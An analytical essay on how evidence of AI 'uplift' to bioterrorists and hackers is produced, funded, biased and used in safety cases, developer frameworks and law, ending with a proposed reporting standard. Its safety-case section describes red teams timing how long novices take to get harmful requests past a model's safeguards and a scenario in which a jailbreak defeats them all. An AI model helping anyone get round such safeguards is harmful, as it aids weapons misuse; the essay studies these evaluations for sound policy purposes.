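Foundations, like companies, can have an interest in the uplift research they fund. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, accused the foundation Open Philanthropy of paying for weak evidence that AI helps bioterrorists. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper, which argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly.

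1a3orn checked the policy paper's citations for evidence that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and evidence that lack of this information is what stops them from making a weapon. None of the citations passed both tests. Anthropic had published its conclusions but not the data behind them. In the most frequently cited experiment, students without scientific training asked chatbots about causing a pandemic, but there was no comparison group using only a search engine. A newer study involving SecureBio also lacked such a group.

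1a3orn then traced the funding. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the first experiment's authors worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn suggested that either the foundation had sincerely wanted to know the answer and had failed to notice the missing control groups, or it had wanted research just good enough for a footnote in a policy paper and had got it.

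The criticism of the methods held up well. One of the newer SecureBio study's authors replied that a search-engine control would have "substantially increased the methodological rigor of the paper". The author agreed that the study couldn't show that existing open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts, but still expected future models to do so.

Commenters on *Propaganda or Science* disputed the accusation about motives more. One, a researcher at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, doubted that the foundation had asked for this work, since it generally let grantees choose their projects. They added that the foundation had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, which employed the researcher who wrote a sceptical paper that 1a3orn cited with approval. Other commenters pointed out that the policy paper didn't recommend banning existing models.

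Grantees' freedom is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy ordered particular results, but it doesn't rule out selection. A foundation that worries about AI and pandemics will naturally fund people who share its worry, and they may see less need for a control group because the danger seems obvious to them. This would produce one-sided evidence without bad faith, which makes selection more plausible than 1a3orn's second explanation. The grant to the institute weakens the case for selection only slightly, since one sceptical paper from a large grantee doesn't show that the foundation looks for sceptics.

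A SecureBio employee said that biosecurity researchers often rely on evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking new laws on the basis of secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach", and should pay people who disagree with it to test its reasoning. This demand is reasonable because secrecy prevents readers from finding errors, whether honest or deliberate.

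Later studies fixed part of the problem by including control groups. These were RAND's comparison of AI with ordinary internet search and the later trials by Zhang's and Hong's teams. Biosecurity organisations helped to run or fund both teams' trials, yet only Zhang's team reported a significant overall benefit from AI. These results count against 1a3orn's claim that funders were paying for research that would always give the same answer, at least for the newer, better-designed studies.

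### Nobody has measured the bias

No published study appears to have measured sponsorship bias in uplift estimates. Medical reviews measure it by sorting studies by funder and comparing their results, but there are far too few uplift studies to do the same. Researchers would need about 125 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like Cochrane's (favourable results in 60% of one group and 76% of the other), and Paskov and colleagues' interviews covered 16 studies in all.

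The existing studies also differ too much to compare easily. Hong's and Zhang's trials, for example, had so little in common that nobody can tell whether their sponsors affected the results.

A better study would follow Oostrom and vary only the sponsor. Two teams, one paid by a developer and the other by a funder with no stake in the result, would test the same model on the same task against the same baseline. Even this study could reliably detect only a very large bias. If AI raised success from 20% to 40% and each team tested 100 people with AI and 100 without it, the bias would have to be about 25 percentage points, more than the uplift itself, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a bias of 10 points with the same probability would take about 2,500 volunteers in total.

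Identical trials would also remove the choices through which a sponsor has most influence. A cheaper study could examine those choices directly, in three steps:

1. Researchers recruit teams with different financial ties and ask each to design a trial of the same model. People who don't know the teams' ties then predict which designs would give high figures and which low.
2. The researchers give every team the same anonymous results and ask for a summary. Independent readers judge whether each summary goes beyond the data.
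3. For real trials, the researchers compare the registered plans with what each team eventually published, and count the trials that never appeared.

The researchers would have to write down which direction they think each funder prefers before looking at any results. Otherwise they could explain any outcome as bias, attributing a developer's high figure to marketing and its low figure to a wish to release the model.

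### Is it fair to judge a figure by its funder?

Some people would call any reference to funding an ad hominem argument, an attack on the person instead of the claim. They are right about arguments that a reader can check in full, such as a proof, which is valid whoever paid for it. 1a3orn's point about the missing control groups also doesn't depend on Open Philanthropy's funding, because a reader can confirm it by looking at the experiments.

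For most uplift figures, a reader has to trust that the publisher chose a fair baseline, reported every trial and described the data accurately. The publisher's interests are therefore relevant, as a witness's are in court. Medical research shows that funding helps to predict results even among studies that pass the usual quality checks, so a study's funding is evidence about choices that the reader can't see.

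An invented example shows how much weight this evidence might deserve. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model gives novices substantial help. A disinterested team would report substantial help 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. A team that benefits from a high figure would report it 90% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it weren't.

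| Report | Chance that the help is real, if the team is disinterested | Chance that the help is real, if the team gains from a high figure |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial help | 80% | 69% |
| No substantial help | 20% | 14% |

The interested team's positive report still raises the reader's estimate from 50% to 69%, so ignoring it would be a mistake. Its negative report is stronger evidence than a disinterested team's because it goes against the team's interest. Likewise, a security vendor's statement that AI has changed little deserves more weight than its statement that AI has changed everything. Adjusting for a closed developer's interest is harder because readers often can't tell which result the company would have preferred.

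The same test applies to critics, who may have built an audience by calling AI risks exaggerated or by accusing companies of hiding them. But dismissing everyone with an interest in the result would exclude too much evidence. Industry helped to fund 68% of the most-cited medical trials in Siena and colleagues' sample, and outsiders can test an unreleased model without its safeguards only if the developer lets them.

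## How uplift figures are used in safety cases and policy

Developers and lawmakers want to know how much harm a model will add, and uplift is only one of the numbers they need to estimate it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get from uplift to added harm. Its example is an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The safety case is an argument that, with its safeguards, the harm the assistant adds on average stays below a chosen threshold, such as a number of deaths a year.

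### The structure of a misuse safety case

Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year as:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm an assistant adds is the difference between the harm calculated for a world with it and for a world without it. An attempt is defined as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and the chance of success depends on how much time the novice is willing to spend. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the harm, and the chance of success without AI. They also use the results of capability tests to estimate the chance of success with an unrestricted model. An uplift trial would be useful for this last estimate.

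To measure how long the safeguards delay an attacker, the developer then pays a red team to get harmful requests past them and records how long this takes. If a novice is willing to spend ten weeks and loses four of them getting round the safeguards, his chance of success is the same as that of someone who has the unrestricted model for six weeks.

Safeguards can also fail after release. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues assumed that somebody discovers a trick that defeats all the safeguards. The risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that could respond within one month would have had time to act. That developer would not have time to stop a type of attack that takes only a few days.

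Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It is useful mainly because it makes a developer write down every assumption, including those nobody has good data for.

### What an uplift of 1.4 or 4 changes

A simpler version of the calculation, with invented numbers, has six steps:

1. There are 1,000 would-be attackers.
2. Each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, which makes 10 attempts.
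3. Without AI, an attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, which makes one success a century.
4. An unrestricted model multiplies the chance of success by either 1.4 or 4.
5. Safeguards remove 90% of that increase.
6. A successful attack kills 10,000 people.

Without AI, attacks are expected to cause 100 deaths a year. With an uplift of 1.4, the model adds 100 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 deaths. With an uplift of 4, it adds 100 × 3 × 0.1 = 30. If the developer's limit is 10 added deaths a year, the model passes at an uplift of 1.4 and fails at 4.

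However, nobody knows how many would-be attackers there are. The table shows what happens if the true number is ten times smaller or larger.

| Would-be attackers | Deaths a year without AI | Added by AI, uplift of 1.4 | Added by AI, uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 300 |

The model passes with 100 attackers and fails with 10,000, whether the uplift is 1.4 or 4. Raising the uplift from 1.4 to 4 multiplies the added deaths by 7.5, while raising the number of attackers from 100 to 10,000 multiplies them by 100. Even a perfect uplift trial would not reduce the hundredfold uncertainty about the number of attackers.

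The two uplifts are close to published figures, the 1.42 that Hong's team estimated for a typical laboratory task and the odds ratio of 4.16 from Zhang's team. Neither is an estimate of how much AI raises the chance of completing an attack, so a developer would need separate evidence to justify using either in step 4. Hong's figure is also uncertain. With 1,000 attackers, its interval of 0.74 to 2.62 corresponds to a range from about 3 fewer deaths a year to 16 more, which extends both below and above the limit.

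A developer can avoid counting attackers by making a claim about relative risk. In this example, the model raises the existing risk by 4% or 30%, however many attackers there are. A relative claim is easier to defend but less informative, since a 30% rise in a tiny risk may matter less than a 4% rise in a large one.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. But more people may try if they expect a chatbot to help them. Suppose attempts double from 10 to 20 a year. At an uplift of 1.4, expected deaths then rise from 100 to 208, so AI adds 108 deaths, compared with 4 if attempts had stayed at 10. Uplift trials can't detect this effect, because the researchers recruit the volunteers and tell them what to attempt.

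### What developers' frameworks ask for

Many AI developers have published a framework that describes the risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Unlike safety rules in aviation and nuclear power, these frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk. Two companies, xAI and Magic, use numerical thresholds, but these are benchmark scores, which don't measure uplift.

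The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 comes closer to an uplift standard. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is a claim about relative risk, but Anthropic doesn't quantify "significantly" or give a test for "strong". It also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

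Anthropic also describes this as a recommendation for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendation regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy's original version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time.

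For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests in its policy a baseline in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. This is useful because, unlike a comparison with the previous model, the baseline stays the same from one release to the next.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also defines its levels in words. A model's capability is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. One commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says that for misuse safeguards it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

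OpenAI, however, acts before it has proof. After only a few days of test results, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions when the model was used as an agent.

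### What governments ask for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is meant to inform governments but makes no policy recommendations. It describes the evidence on biological uplift as mixed. Its main evidence for a large effect is Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which it calls a "real-world uplift study" even though the participants only wrote plans. The report adds that larger studies are needed to confirm such results. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the null result of the laboratory trial by Hong's team, which came out in the same month as the report.

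The report is more cautious about cyberattacks. It concludes that AI has made attacks faster and increased their scale, but that its effect on the number of attacks is unknown, because a recorded increase may only reflect better detection.

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, the code covers evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, information security and the reporting of serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

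None of the three sets a maximum uplift or a standard of proof comparable to a civil court's "more likely than not". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, but these are for the severity of the harm rather than the strength of evidence required. The incident reports won't fill the gap, because they can show that a model played a part in some harm but not whether the harm would have happened without it.

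This vagueness may come partly from the companies. GovAI describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Requiring a company to publish its framework doesn't clarify what counts as a "significant" increase in risk if the framework leaves the term undefined. Anthropic would like outside bodies to decide which safety arguments are good enough, and countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. Researchers are still working out what those standards should be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, lists both uplift studies and "practical thresholds" for unacceptable risk as priorities.

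### When weak evidence is enough

A decision-maker may have good reason to act on a danger that is probably not real. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit whether or not the danger is real, and prevents 51 units of harm if it is. A false alarm then costs 1 unit, while missing a real danger costs 50 units more than acting would have. If p is the probability that the danger is real, acting is better on average when:

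50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%.

Even a biased report can raise the probability above that level. Say a policymaker starts at 1% and then reads a report of substantial uplift by a team that gains from high figures. In the previous section's example, such a team was 2.25 times as likely to report substantial uplift when it was real as when it wasn't. The policymaker's estimate rises to 2.2%, which is enough to justify the safeguard. But the chance that the danger isn't real is still almost 98%, so a policymaker can be right to act on the report even if its figure is unreliable.

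By the same reasoning, a negative result may not be enough to reject the safeguard. Hong's team estimated that its trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If a policymaker thinks a danger of that size is 10% likely and such a trial finds nothing, the estimate falls only to about 7%, still well above the level at which the safeguard is worthwhile.

A measure that costs more or prevents less harm needs stronger evidence of danger. If a measure cost ten times as much as the safeguard, or prevented only a tenth of the harm, the danger would have to be about 20% likely to justify it. The same evidence might therefore support a filter on dangerous requests but not a ban on releasing the model.

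The ratio of 50 is also invented. With a ratio of 5, the required probability is 17%, and with a ratio of 500 it is 0.2%. Anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can use this argument to justify almost any precaution, so the cost estimates need as much scrutiny as the uplift figure.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, 17 researchers argued that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They reasoned that a law passed without a clear understanding of the danger may do more harm than good, because it may restrict useful work without addressing the real problem. Many of the same researchers later recommended that policymakers focus on the risk AI adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines, which would give uplift figures a central role.

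In the meantime, the researchers want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They think people who disagree about the danger could still agree in advance on what to do if particular evidence appears.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that the available evidence is a poor guide to what matters because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful missions contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before it exploded in 1986.

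Casper and colleagues' best argument distinguishes two kinds of rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence, which governments may never get if they put off requiring disclosure.

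The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans make it seem, and weighing the consequences of error supports the position they share. Weak evidence is enough to justify disclosure, because it imposes little burden, but a ban on release needs stronger evidence. California has followed roughly this course. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, arguing that regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science". The state has since adopted SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure.

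The two sides still disagree about how long governments should wait before imposing limits and who has to prove what. Those who want strong evidence first worry that a bad law will be hard to repeal. Casper and colleagues worry more that companies will always be able to ask for one more study, as tobacco companies did. Both worries apply to uplift research, because models change faster than large trials can produce results.

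Casper and colleagues are probably too quick to treat the cost of process rules as negligible. Their example is a company that has to register a model unnecessarily, which is only paperwork. A proper uplift trial costs far more, nearly $2 million for the laboratory study, so requiring one for every model would be hard on small developers.

### What exaggerated figures cost

The error-cost calculation shows only that a false alarm can be worth the harm it does. Some people overlook that harm when they defend inflated figures for making others take security seriously.

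Unreliable uplift figures can lead organisations to spend money on the wrong defences. Constantin (2026), in *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks such an attack is "highly likely". The same agency found that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote access services. Attackers may well have used AI in some of these incidents, but defenders can close many of the openings with software updates and better login security, whether or not the attacker uses AI. A company that hears that AI drives 80% of ransomware and buys an AI detection product before fixing its known flaws is probably less safe than it could have been for the same money.

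Exaggeration can also lead to restrictions on useful research. Security staff look for software flaws with the same methods as attackers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools. In biology, much of the knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also helps researchers develop medicines. Even an accurate filter affects many legitimate users, because they far outnumber attackers. If it wrongly blocks 1% of ten million legitimate biology questions, it blocks 100,000. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, which helps established researchers but does less for a student or a small laboratory without the right credentials.

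Finally, exaggeration makes later warnings less believable. Clymer and colleagues say that overly conservative safety evaluations risk "crying wolf". Suppose readers learn that a publisher reports substantial uplift 90% of the time, whether or not it is real. Its next report then gives them no information about whether the uplift is real, so a policymaker who thought a danger was 1% likely will still think so. That is below the 2% needed to justify the safeguard, so the safeguard will seem unjustified even if the danger is real this time.

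## What evidence a figure should come with

Readers can tell a reliable warning from a routine one only if the figure comes with enough information to check it. Researchers have written plenty of advice on what to include. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommended practices from 52 studies of AI evaluation and found agreement that reporting is a weak point.

Most official advice covers automated tests of models. The guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the international measurement network, leaves out red-teaming and expert assessment. A draft from the US standards agency NIST, open for comment until March 2026, covers only automated benchmarks. Neither would help much in judging a trial with volunteers, let alone a survey of ransomware victims.

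### Reporting standards for system cards

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in system cards. Researchers from organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI chose its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts. A reviewer gives each test one point for every criterion the card fully meets and half a point for each one it partly meets.

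Some of these criteria address gaps in the system cards of 2025 and 2026. They require a developer to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, justify those scores, and disclose whether it chose them before running the test. If Anthropic had needed to justify its fivefold threshold for Claude Opus 4, someone might have noticed that reaching it could require a score of 125%. The developer must also state what results would have changed its conclusion, which is what Mowshowitz wanted to know about Mythos 5.2.

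The standard grades only how completely a test is reported, so a developer can get full marks for a badly designed one. It also applies only to benchmarks, but an appendix offers provisional advice for human uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. The advice is that researchers should report how they chose the task, whom the volunteers were meant to represent, how much AI training the volunteers had, what effects the study was too small to detect, and what they did to prevent cheating.

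The interviewees also described less obvious problems. A company that recruits its own employees may get volunteers who are more technically skilled than most attackers. Giving a control group internet access without AI is getting harder because search engines now include it. In a shared laboratory, one volunteer's mistake can contaminate equipment and spoil other people's work. Many interviewees considered tasks done only on paper or a computer "highly dubious" as stand-ins for realistic routes to a weapon, a criticism that applies to most trials in developers' system cards.

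### Guidelines for trials

RAND's preliminary suggestions of May 2025 cover human uplift studies from design to documentation. They include registering the analysis in advance and giving a baseline for comparison. RAND names its sponsors, among them Open Philanthropy, the foundation that 1a3orn accused of paying for weak evidence on bioterrorism. Readers can judge whether that funding influenced the advice, though advance registration and a stated baseline would make uplift harder to exaggerate as well as harder to understate.

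The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) are more demanding and include a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. Suppose researchers test 100 possible effects, of which 10 are real, in trials with 80% power. They detect eight of the real effects. At the usual threshold of 0.05, they also get an average of 4.5 false positives from the other 90, so 36% of their positive findings are wrong. At 0.005, about 5% are wrong.

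The stricter threshold helps less if the effects are likely to be real, and a chatbot quite plausibly gives at least some help. If 50 of the 100 effects are real, false alarms make up 6% of positive findings at 0.05 and less than 1% at 0.005. The stricter threshold also requires about 70% more people in each trial to keep the same power. A developer could misuse it by reporting "no significant uplift" when the P value was 0.01.

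Gipiškis and colleagues reduce this danger by grading evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of calling results "significant" or "non-significant". They also want researchers to report every effect with its confidence interval. On this scale, the laboratory trial's result for growing cells among regular attenders (P = 0.025) would probably count as suggestive.

The guidelines also require a single main outcome and a minimum level of agreement between graders. Researchers must disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models.

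The most useful part for readers may be a template for wording claims, with places for the people and task, the kind of AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. The main result from Hong's team fits it. Among 153 novices, AI access changed the share who completed all three core tasks over eight weeks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to +6.9), compared with the internet alone. The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks doesn't fit, because it has no comparison.

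Gipiškis and colleagues also argue that the strength of a claim should depend on how thoroughly outsiders can check it. At the lowest of their four levels, researchers only disclose what they did. At the second, they share their data and code. At the third, an independent party verifies them, and at the fourth, others repeat the analysis or the whole study.

In large checks of social and behavioural research, 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. When teams repeated studies with new participants, the effects were typically less than half the original size. Uplift trials may hold up better, but there is little reason to trust the decimals in a figure like 4.16.

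Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves research. They also exclude observational studies, and so don't cover incident counts or surveys.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who would give up significance testing, argue that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But developers already make yes-or-no decisions when they compare trial results with thresholds to choose a model's safeguards. A study can also both test for an effect and describe how AI changes what people do. The 33 guidelines recommend interviews, chat logs and screen recordings to help explain the numbers.

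### What medicine offers

In medicine, researchers register a trial before it begins, report it according to a common checklist, and judge how much confidence the combined evidence on a question deserves. Registration has spread to other fields. According to the Center for Global Development, researchers registered about 1,650 trials in two economics registries in 2024, up from just under 1,000 in 2019.

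CONSORT, the main checklist for reporting medical trials, includes a diagram showing how many people joined, dropped out and were included in the analysis. This matters for uplift trials because results can depend on who stays, as the cell-growing result did in the laboratory trial. A companion checklist, SPIRIT, covers the plan that researchers write before a trial. Both have extensions for medical AI, but Gipiškis and colleagues note that these extensions assume the AI system stays the same, whereas chatbots change often.

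GRADE is a method for rating the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and observational evidence at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for bias, conflicting results, imprecision or signs of selective publication. They also lower it for indirectness, when the people or outcomes studied differ from those the question is about.

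Under GRADE, the laboratory trial would start at high certainty as evidence about real bioweapons attacks. It would probably lose one level for its wide interval and at least one more because its volunteers weren't attackers, ending at low or very low. Incident counts and surveys would start at low and probably end at very low. GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from certainty, so a panel can strongly recommend action on weak evidence in some life-threatening situations.

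CONSORT doesn't cover surveys, but pollsters have their own disclosure rules. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, for example, expects them to publish the exact wording of their questions. That wording would have helped to settle whether Semperis could validly add 40% and 44%.

### A proposed standard

The eight requirements below are a proposal, and no organisation has adopted them. They combine parts of these standards with the lessons of research on sponsorship bias, and apply to prevalence figures as well as trials. Anyone who publishes a figure on AI and attackers should:

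1. State what the figure measures and the unit of count, and use the same unit in the headline.
2. Define AI use clearly enough that two people working separately would label the same cases in the same way, and report how well they agreed.
3. Give the baseline, or state plainly that there is none and that the figure therefore doesn't measure uplift.
4. Give the absolute numbers behind any percentage or ratio, with a measure of uncertainty.
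5. Fix the main outcome and any threshold before seeing the results, and report later changes.
6. Disclose who paid, who has financial ties to the result, and who could have delayed or prevented publication.
7. Let someone independent rerun the analysis from the original records, in confidence if necessary.
8. Give the dates of the data and the versions of the models, and set a date after which nobody should rely on the figure without a new check.

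The second requirement needs a measure that allows for lucky agreement. Suppose two analysts each label 80 of 100 attacks as AI-enabled and give 70 attacks the same label. That sounds respectable, but two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06

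A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the analysts had agreed on 94 attacks, kappa would have been 0.81. Low agreement shows that the definition isn't clear enough to support a count. The labels can still be wrong when agreement is high, since both analysts could share the same mistaken idea of AI.

Baselines are a known weakness even in ordinary AI testing. *Position*, a paper on comparisons between models and people, reviewed 115 human baselines and found shortcomings in how researchers produced them. A developer reporting uplift should describe what the control group could use. If it has results against both internet search and the previous model, it should report both.

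High and low figures can have different expiry dates. If a trial shows that a 2025 model helped novices, a more capable 2026 model can probably help them too, unless it has better safeguards. If the 2025 model didn't help, that is much weaker evidence that the newer one won't. A finding of low uplift should therefore expire when a clearly more capable model appears, or after a year if none does. A finding of high uplift can remain evidence of danger for longer, but its exact size goes out of date just as quickly because the baseline also changes.

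### Matching the demands to the use

Requiring all eight for every figure would be excessive, because weak evidence can be enough to justify a precaution that takes little effort. The requirements should be stricter when more depends on the figure.

| Use of the figure | What it should come with |
|---|---|
| Public warning | Unit of count, definition, baseline or a statement that there is none, absolute numbers, funding and date |
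| Budget or law | All eight requirements, including an independent rerun |
| Safety case | All eight, plus a second study by another team and evidence that the tasks and volunteers fit the threat model |

If a government has to act before an independent rerun is possible, it could rely on evidence good enough for a warning, provided it sets a date to review the measure. There is more time to check the evidence before passing a permanent law or approving a large budget.

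A safety case needs more than one study because a single trial covers only some of the routes an attacker might take. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. They recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs, since tighter control tends to make a trial less realistic.

### Four figures put to the test

The table applies the eight requirements to the share of ransomware attacks that Siegel and colleagues attributed to groups using AI, the share of victims in Semperis's survey, and the biology trials' two main estimates of uplift.

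| Requirement | 80.83% (Siegel and colleagues) | 84% (Semperis) | 1.42 times (Hong and colleagues) | 4.16 times (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Labels groups but counts attacks | Switches between victims and attacks | Clear: chance of success at a typical task | An odds ratio, easily mistaken for a ratio of scores |
| Definition of AI use | Vague, no agreement reported | Vague, relies on victims' judgement | Clear: researchers assigned access | Clear: researchers assigned access |
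| Baseline | None | None | Internet only | Internet only |
| Numbers and uncertainty | Counts given, but the total is doubtful | Sample size given, but possible double counting | Given, interval 0.74 to 2.62 | Given, interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Fixed in advance | No sign of it | No sign of it | Trial registered, but this analysis came after the results | No registration mentioned |
| Funding and control | Employers named, other ties disputed | Sponsor named | Disclosed | Employers named, no funder named |
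| Independent rerun | Arithmetic only | Not from the published summary | Plan and code public | Only summary results public |
| Date and expiry | Conflicting years, no expiry | First half of 2026, no expiry | Mid-2025 models, no expiry | Mid-2025 models, no expiry |

Adding up the passes would be misleading, because a strength in one row can't make up for a gap in another. For example, fully disclosing the funding wouldn't give the 80.83% figure a baseline. Gipiškis and colleagues make the same point about their guidelines.

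The 80.83% figure isn't reliable enough even for a public warning, because nobody can tell which attacks involved AI. The survey could support a modest warning if Semperis reworded the result to say that, of 1,200 professionals at organisations disrupted by ransomware, 40% reported an attack they believed was based on AI. That would be useful evidence of what victims think they are facing.

The 1.42 estimate comes from the best-documented of the four studies, but it is exploratory, and its interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. It is a good reason to fund a larger trial but a poor basis for a law that assumes AI raises success by 42%. Anyone who cites it should also give the result of the team's preregistered analysis, which was slightly negative.

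The 4.16 figure easily meets the 0.005 threshold. Based on the reported interval, chance alone would produce an effect this large far less than once in a million trials. But statistical strength doesn't show that the questions represent an attack, and most of the tests relied on the same ten people. The figure supports a warning that AI has weakened one barrier, lack of knowledge. Before a legislature relies on it, Zhang's team would need to let someone check the individual results, and another team should repeat the study.

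None of the four figures could support a safety case by itself.

### Information hazards and trade secrets

The most serious objection to openness is that true information can help attackers. Grading schemes for bioweapons plans are the clearest case, but an attacker could learn which model to use even from a result published without details. Developers therefore have good reason to withhold some information.

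*STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a developer give sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the system card what it has seen. Developers can also redact selectively. One of the standard's invented examples hides the pathogen and the method but shows the question's structure, the length of the hidden passages and how hard the question is compared with others in the test, so readers can still tell how demanding the test is.

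An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested giving different audiences different levels of detail. The public could see the number of participants, the baseline, the average and maximum scores, and the confidence intervals. Approved researchers could see each participant's score, and a security-cleared reviewer could see the tasks and the grading scheme. If a result would attract attackers, the developer could delay publication until its safeguards were ready, much as security researchers give a software company time to fix a flaw before they publish it.

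Reviewing a developer's records only works if the reviewer is independent. The developer could choose a friendly reviewer, or show a strict reviewer only the convenient records. The reviewer's statement should disclose who chose and paid the reviewer, and list any records the developer refused to provide. It should also include any disagreements, which a short note of approval could hide.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold evidence, because a survey question, a sample size or the time allowed for a task is rarely a valuable secret. Yet one of Paskov's interviewees complained that system cards often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week. Some details are more sensitive. A security vendor has to protect its customers' names, and a developer may want to hide how it gets the best performance from a model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from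 Canada's industry department (ISED), sets a reasonable minimum: enough information for people to understand the results, trust them and use them responsibly.

Researchers who depend on a developer for access may struggle to insist even on this much. Another interviewee recommended that researchers secure the right to publish by contract, but Paskov and colleagues warn that some have too little bargaining power to do so. A law or a funder could require that right for any study that a developer cites in a safety case.

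### Cost, delay and the risk of blocking warnings

Rigorous trials are slow. According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Requiring every model to pass such a trial before release would stop most releases or, more likely, lead companies to run trials too small to be useful.

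METR's proposal of two large trials a year, with quick tests of each new model in between, avoids this. According to the post, the approach works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Developers can't tighten the safeguards on copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so they need better evidence before release.

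Cost is less of an obstacle to laboratory trials than it seems. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, while METR's post estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but within months models often score too high for the benchmark to be useful. Companies could share the cost of large trials, but they shouldn't control publication of the results.

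Most of the eight requirements take little effort to meet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that many of the sample answers to its own criteria took only a few sentences. Semperis could have published its question and answer options with almost no extra work. Independent reruns and repeat studies are expensive, which is a good reason to reserve them for figures on which a lot depends.

Strict standards could also become an excuse for ignoring every alarming result. The proposed standard limits that risk by restricting what people claim and how they use a figure, not whether they publish it. For instance, Anthropic's November 2025 account of an espionage campaign has no baseline, so it can't measure uplift, but it can still support a warning that a model has carried out most steps of a real intrusion.

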